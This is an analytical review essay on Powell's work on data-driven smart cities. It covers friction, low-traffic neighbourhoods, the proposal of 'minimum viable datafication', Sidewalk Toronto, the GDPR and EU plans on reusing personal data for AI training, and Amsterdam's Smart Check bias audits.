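Powell takes the idea of friction from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who described how tense encounters can produce relationships of negotiation. Powell uses the term for disagreement, gaps and mismatches between kinds of knowledge in cities. She claims, roughly, that when people who know a problem in different ways argue over data, they can find out what the data leaves out and form relationships that help them do something about it. She doesn't think all disagreement is good. For it to help in this way, people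 have to accept their differences, expect things to keep changing and care about staying on good terms. The city also has to invest in dealing with the points of friction it finds.

The Bristol pilot partly fits this. Trying to use the humidity readings drew attention to the missing damp inspector, which more data alone would not have revealed. Powell presents this as a way of identifying what is at stake, and doesn't claim that the council hired anyone. The dispute over selling Frogboxes is better evidence because it ended in an agreement, whereas the dispute over circuit boards ended with people walking out. Perhaps they ended differently because the new company and the rest of the group still needed each other, while an Arduino enthusiast could build something else.

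At Spitalfields, growers from different backgrounds enjoyed meeting and swapping crops, and one told Heitlinger and colleagues that the project's strength was drawing on migrants' expertise. But gardening brought them together, and it's hard to find a disagreement about data that made them closer. So neither case shows friction leading to a better public decision, and only Bristol shows it leading to much of a settlement. Powell's summary of the book ends by asking what solidarity people can build around friction, and she was right to leave that question open on this evidence.

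Both projects also had funding, patient organizers and participants who had volunteered. The Bristol team ran 45 events to reach five homes. A council that wants to change a main route through a borough has to deal with everyone who uses it, including people who would never come to a workshop.

### Low-traffic neighbourhoods

Powell's summary mentions traffic-free streets and community gardens as examples of the fragile commons that people keep building. Her next studies were about people who hated a similar measure, the low-traffic neighbourhood (LTN), which uses planters, bollards or cameras to stop drivers cutting through residential streets. Residents can still reach their homes by car, but sometimes by a longer route. Several inner London councils introduced LTNs as experiments during the Covid lockdowns. They relied on traffic counts, air-quality data and climate models, and consulted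 residents only after the barriers were in place.

For *Objectivity vs affect* (2024), Powell spent two years studying a private Facebook group that presented itself as a supportive space for working-class critics of LTNs. Members came to associate numerical data with inequality and with an elite that excluded them. They called their own posts "vernacular data", meaning evidence from everyday life that should be considered alongside the council's figures. Over time, strongly emotional posts in the group began to support conspiratorial content, while right-wing media gave similar stories wider legitimacy.

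In a hypothetical case, a council counts cars on a closed street and reports that traffic has halved. A care worker who drives between clients writes that each trip now takes ten minutes longer. Both can be right, and by the book's argument the mismatch is valuable because the council learns about a delay that its counters don't measure. But if the consultation form covers only air quality and road safety, the care worker can't report the delay there, whereas people on Facebook will at least respond to the complaint.

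Powell follows this process further in *Data-based frictions in civic action* (2024), based on posts in a Facebook group opposed to LTNs. When people had no way to make their opposition heard, they began to treat all government-collected data as illegitimate, produced their own evidence and formed a shared identity around feeling shut out. The chapter returns to the suggestion in *Undoing Optimization* that allowing friction might make data-based policy more legitimate. Powell adds that strong feelings need a place in a process that other people recognize as valid, or they turn into animosity.

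A third paper, *Unintended Consequences of Data-driven public participation*, connects this to "agonistic data practices", Crooks and Currie's term for using data to contest official interpretations. "Agonistic" comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to take part. Powell concludes that contesting data only works this way under certain normative conditions. Without them it can add to polarization, especially when a consultation restricts what people may contribute, gives numbers more weight than feelings and leaves little room for dissent.

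These studies can't establish that poor consultation caused the hostility. People who join a private group against LTNs are already opposed to them, and conspiracy theories were spreading widely during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to traffic planning. The group was also not a guide to public opinion, since Labour councillors who tweeted in favour of LTNs did no worse than their colleagues in London's 2022 elections. A stronger test would compare boroughs that consulted before building with boroughs that consulted afterwards, and follow people who objected in each. It would also have to separate being heard from getting one's way, since drivers who receive a careful reply may still not feel heard if the road stays blocked.

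Even so, the studies change the book's argument quite a lot. Besides making room for friction, a city seems to need an institution that will listen, answer and sometimes change its plans, for example by letting disabled residents drive through the barrier. Hybrid knowledge also has a problem. If official figures have no special authority over lived experience, people need some other way to reject false claims. At the farm the plants supplied one, because a grower with a wrong theory of kodu got no gourds. The Facebook group had no such check, so someone could be wrong about the council's motives for two years and still become more popular.

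### Do the critics make it worse?

Powell blames the way councils consult and the social media spaces where dissent ends up. In *Populist Dissent and Digital Urbanism*, a commentary in *Buildings and Cities*, Cowley asks whether academic critics of smart cities may contribute too. He points out that some of the British public have combined traffic cameras, 5G masts and the "15-minute city", a plan for putting daily services close to home, into a single story about oppression. Critical scholars likewise try to expose hidden power behind ordinary technology, and they often stress how new and far-reaching it is. Cowley worries that such dramatic claims could intensify the dissent. He is writing about the field in general, not Powell in particular.

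He sensibly suggests that scholars describe data systems as one more layer on an old city, insist that no dataset captures the whole of urban life, and point out that governments relied on opaque calculations long before smart cities. Powell already does the second at length. The third would help especially with traffic, because people who know how long computers have been retiming traffic lights are less likely to see a camera as the start of a new tyranny.

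Cowley puts the danger as a question, and offers no evidence that people who fear 5G masts have been reading urban theory. Powell could reply that members of the Facebook group had a complaint about their own streets before they had a conspiracy theory, and that if scholars soften their criticism, people with such complaints will have fewer reasonable allies. She could add that her best examples are the opposite of a conspiracy. Bristol City Council wasn't using the frog-shaped sensors to watch tenants secretly. It lacked an inspector, which anyone could check. The reply works less well for her broader statements. In her summary of the book, she warns that prioritizing digital data encourages "constant surveillance", and that too narrow an idea of smartness "has brought us to the brink", but she doesn't say what we are on the brink of.

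## Minimum viable datafication: the proposal, its reception and AI governance

Powell's remedy is more modest than that warning might suggest. She proposes a right to "minimum viable datafication", under which a service collects only the data its present function needs. She doesn't ask cities to switch off their sensors or give up AI. The name plays on the start-up term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a firm can release to find out whether anyone wants it. Start-ups hope to add to that product later, but Powell wants data collection to stay small.

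A city that followed the principle of minimum viable datafication would let data decay, for example by deleting old records, rather than keep it in case it becomes valuable or can be used to train a model that nobody has designed yet. It would also leave room for other kinds of knowledge, so that a housing officer with few sensor readings has a reason to talk to the tenant.

The last part matters because a city learns nothing from deleting data alone. A bus company that wipes its passenger records every week protects people's privacy but still doesn't know that parents with prams can't board. Powell calls the principle necessary but not sufficient.

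Powell's emphasis on viability also covers more than a privacy rule would. If a council needs a live feed from each bin to empty them, collections stop when the supplier goes bankrupt, whereas a service based on a fixed weekly round and a telephone number could continue.

Others have reached similar conclusions. *Just Enough City?*, a post on the Edgeryders forum, extends the technologist Rachel Coldicutt's argument that public services online should provide the basics and collect as little as possible. It takes a stricter position than Powell and argues that a city must not collect data about people at all where it cannot get meaningful consent, because nobody can opt out of a public street.

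### Sidewalk Toronto

Sidewalk Toronto was close to the opposite of minimum viable datafication. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district called Quayside on about 12 acres of lakefront. The company planned traffic signals that would respond to pedestrians and kerbs whose use would change during the day. It also wanted a shared digital infrastructure on which other firms could later build services, so part of the case for the sensors depended on uses that nobody had yet invented.

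Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned in October 2018 after learning that other firms in the district might not have to remove identifying details when they collected data. The company proposed an independent "urban data trust" to approve the collection and use of data from public places. The trust could have refused a bad use, but the company designed it for a district that would produce a great deal of data regardless. Waterfront Toronto rejected the trust in 2019, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

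Nobody built the district, so there is no evidence of whether the sensors would have made the streets better or worse. Many opponents also objected to a private company planning public land and to its ambitions for a much larger area of the waterfront, and collecting less data would not have addressed those objections.

### Making datasets hard to link

The legal scholar Julie Cohen uses the term "semantic discontinuity" for gaps and inconsistencies between systems of information. In *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012), she argues that people need such gaps to develop and change without every institution fitting them into one consistent profile. For a city, this means deliberately making datasets hard to link. If the library and the bus company use unrelated card numbers, nobody can easily discover that the person borrowing books on bankruptcy also travels to a debt clinic every Tuesday.

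Powell's principle needs something like this because a city could keep fifty minimal datasets and still describe a resident's life in detail if all fifty used the same identity number.

Gaps in data sharing can also do harm. British inquiries into the deaths of abused children have repeatedly found that several agencies each had worrying information that they failed to share. Open Referral was also right to remove gaps between directories of services, since a food bank's opening hours reveal nothing about anyone's private life. A sensible city would make it easy to link data about services but difficult to link data about people, with narrow exceptions for emergencies such as a child in danger.

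### What would it add to the GDPR?

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a version of which Britain kept after Brexit, already covers much of the proposal. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). It may collect and use only the data it needs for those purposes (data minimisation), and may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs it for them (storage limitation). A council that stores years of street video in case it proves useful is probably already breaking the law.

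Powell's principle would cover more than the GDPR, which applies only to personal data. The GDPR does not cover a table of closed pothole reports with the names removed, but such a table can still lead a council to shift money from libraries to potholes.

Powell's proposal would also subject the purpose of data collection to more scrutiny. Under the GDPR an organization chooses its own purposes, within limits, and "improving mobility" can justify far more collection than "retiming the lights on this road". Regulators can object that a purpose is too vague, but they don't decide whether a city should want the service. Powell thinks citizens should have a say in that.

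A third difference is less clearly an improvement. With safeguards, Article 5 treats using data for research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, and allows longer storage for these uses. A ban on stockpiling data for future use would seem to rule out this practice, which medical researchers rely on.

The GDPR also has regulators who can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. No one enforces minimum viable datafication, so a council could adopt it as a slogan and face no penalty for ignoring it.

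### An illustration with a road junction

In a hypothetical example that is not Powell's, a council wants to retime the traffic lights at one junction. It could store video, which at 25 frames a second comes to 2.16 million images a day, or it could count passing vehicles every 15 minutes and store 96 counts a day. If it deletes each count after 90 days, it never holds more than 8,640 of them.

A vehicle count contains no faces or number plates, so the police cannot use it to find out who drove to a protest, and a hacker who steals it learns only when the road is busy. But this protection depends on how the council produces the count. A wire loop under the road detects metal and cannot record faces, but a camera that counts vehicles and discards the pictures could start keeping them after a software update. The council would therefore have to inspect the device as well as the database.

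By keeping only counts, the council also loses the ability to study past near-misses. Serious crashes at any one junction are rare, so engineers use near-misses to find dangerous places before someone gets hurt. One common measure is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. To calculate it, or to train a model that detects near-misses, engineers need to know where everyone was at each fraction of a second, and they cannot recover that from a total of 212 vehicles between 8:00 and 8:15. If the council had kept its video, it could have started training a model at once.

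Powell's principle would still allow a study of near-misses, since preventing injuries is a present function too. The council could put up cameras for two weeks, extract the paths that people and vehicles took, and delete the footage. It would lose some time and have no footage of the incident that prompted the study.

The 90-day limit also prevents the council from comparing this October with last October, so it cannot tell whether a nearby low-traffic neighbourhood has changed the traffic. The council could keep an average weekday for each season, which would add 96 numbers each time, but it would have to decide to do so before the data are deleted.

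The counter also doesn't record people waiting to cross. A council that only wants to move vehicles can collect the minimum data and still run the junction badly for parents walking their children to school. Collecting less doesn't help these parents unless someone also asks them about the crossing.

### How readers received the book

The most prominent praise for the book comes from endorsements by Rob Kitchin, Jennifer Gabrys, Louise Amoore, Shannon Mattern and Mark Graham. Kitchin called it "erudite and thought-provoking", and Graham called it essential for anyone concerned with how the cities of tomorrow can work. All five know the field well, but endorsements differ from reviews because publishers gather them to sell books and don't print any reservations.

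A reader from the Restart Project, a London charity that helps people repair electronics, praised the book but found it dense and short of practical advice. That is a fair complaint about minimum viable datafication, because an officer applying it at the junction would have to work out the deletion period, the exceptions and the seasonal averages alone.

Reviews in academic journals are hard to find. In *Data Power between Residue and Rupture*, Cowan (2026) reviewed and admired the collection that contains Powell's later chapter, but did not discuss the chapter.

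The launch event that Fairbairn summarizes went into more depth, though the setting was friendly, since its host, the Ada Lovelace Institute, also supported a research network that Powell directed. Powell appeared with Daniel Greene, whose book *The Promise of Access* (2021) is about American public institutions. Greene argued that as the welfare state shrinks, these institutions run short of money and lose their sense of purpose. They then accept private funding for renovations and coding classes, on the theory that technology and new skills will solve social problems. He calls this frantic experimenting "bootstrapping".

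Greene and Powell had similar diagnoses but different remedies. Greene pointed to teachers' unions, which had gained momentum during the pandemic school closures. Powell pointed to the commons, including a short-lived network in Athens on which members shared files, apps and chat almost entirely outside the internet. Drivers can't stop a road sensor from counting their cars the way a union can stop work until an employer negotiates. Fairbairn's summary doesn't mention minimum viable datafication, but Greene's example suggests that what the proposal most lacks is an organization strong enough to make a city comply.

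### What Powell says about AI

The book's proposal relates most directly to AI where Powell rejects keeping data as training material. *Data ethics in practice* (Powell, 2023), her chapter for Söderström and Datta, discusses AI more but does not use the phrase "minimum viable datafication".

Powell criticizes companies for publishing ethical principles instead of changing what they do. Google, for instance, set up an external ethics council for AI in 2019 and abandoned it within a week. She also thinks organizations use rules such as the GDPR to turn ethics into compliance, or postpone the ethical questions until they have already collected the data. She still wants the rules, and particularly stresses enforcing them, since governments can suspend them in a crisis.

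Powell's discussion of training data distinguishes two kinds of bias. A system that learns from American health records will miss people who could not get treatment, which is a bias of exclusion. Designers can also build in assumptions about minorities, for example about diabetes, which is a bias of inclusion. Powell writes that the systems Palantir brought to the National Health Service (NHS) "will have been trained" on American data, but cites no evidence, and much of Palantir's pandemic work was joining datasets. The general point holds for any model that learns only from people who saw a doctor.

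The chapter's treatment of NHS records fits awkwardly with the rest of the book. Powell describes the records as a collective store of beneficial data and worries that a private company will capture their value. But they have that value only if somebody keeps them, often for uses that the doctors who wrote them did not have in mind. A strict version of minimum viable datafication would forbid keeping them for such uses. Powell could reply that a public store differs from a private one, but then the principle would have to cover who owns and benefits from data as well as how much a service collects.

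Anything further about AI policy is an inference from Powell's work. The most natural inference is that a city should not let a supplier train models on data that residents provided for another purpose.

### Reusing personal data to train models

European governments are moving in the other direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could use personal data to train and operate AI without consent by relying on "legitimate interest", an existing legal basis in the GDPR. Member states rejected this clause in a compromise text in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the rejection as final. But the governments' agreed position, announced on 21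 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored the clause.

People would keep the right to object. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. Sensitive data, such as health information, could appear in a training set only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

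The campaign group noyb thinks the balancing would be a formality. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text presumes the company's interest prevails, even for decades-old chats and social media posts, and calls this "digital expropriation". The right to object may also come too late because, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

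The clause is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the governments. Shortly before the governments agreed, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, wrote that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments refused to narrow the definition of personal data, a change that European data protection authorities had opposed. But KIberblick notes that part of the idea returned in a clause on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the people in it, but would count again if the company passed it to someone who can. Its legal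 status would therefore depend on how easily the holder can link it to other information, which gives cities a practical reason to take Cohen's gaps seriously.

Britain has no special clause for AI training. Developers there commonly rely on legitimate interest, and must show that they need the data and that people's rights don't outweigh their interest. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirmed that commercial work can count as scientific research, for which data can be reused more freely. It also listed some further uses that are automatically compatible with the purpose the data was collected for.

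A council can control AI training more directly through its contracts than through any of these laws. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on a council's behalf must follow the council's instructions, so the contract can forbid training AI on that data. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest as the legal basis for processing data in their official tasks.

### Who sets the minimum?

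Powell's chapter comes closest to an answer with a plan for Walworth, a neighbourhood of 40,000 people in south London. Working with Ratio Research, Powell hoped to help set up as many as 15 "data clubs" of 20 people each. Members would save between £1 and £5 a week together, collect data about health and their community, and meet every two weeks to discuss it. A neighbourhood ethics committee would connect the clubs and help them decide how to collect, govern and perhaps share the data.

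Even at full size, the clubs would include fewer than one resident in a hundred. The committee could advise the clubs and start a difficult conversation with the council, but it would have no power to remove a camera. The residents Powell's team spoke to wanted to know where the green spaces were, what was going on locally and whether other mothers lived nearby. They were not asking for less data, so if residents set the minimum, it may be quite high. Neighbours who disagree about a traffic barrier will probably also disagree about where to set that minimum.

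Amsterdam is a test case with more at stake. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed how the city had built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials consulted an advisory council that included benefit recipients. Its members objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot. Powell criticizes the narrow role of committees that can comment only on how officials use data, not on whether they should use it.

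### Bias audits and models from elsewhere

Smart Check also poses a problem for the idea of collecting less data. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the team adjusted it. In the live pilot, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city dropped the project. Analysts could detect these differences only because they knew applicants' nationality and gender, which the model did not need for its predictions.

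A city could treat auditing as a present function and give the demographic data to a separate auditor, who deletes it afterwards. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) reports that the separate AI part of the omnibus, agreed in May 2026, also permits processing of such data. But Amsterdam's adjusted model looked fairer before the pilot than it did in use. An auditor would have to keep checking for as long as the model runs, and so could hold the data for many years before deleting it.

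Powell's principle is even harder to apply to general-purpose models, because developers train them before anyone has settled what they are for, so there is no present function by which to judge how much data is necessary. If lawmakers applied the principle to developers, they would rule out almost all training of this kind. If they applied it only to cities, a council could comply by collecting no data itself and still buy a model trained on other people's data.

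The council at the junction could do this now by buying a near-miss detector that a company trained on video from another city. Its own residents would keep their privacy, but only because people elsewhere were filmed instead, and those people had no say in the council's decision. The detector might also work badly, for instance if few people cycle where the company filmed. To find out, the council would have to record some video of its own junction and have someone check what the detector missed.
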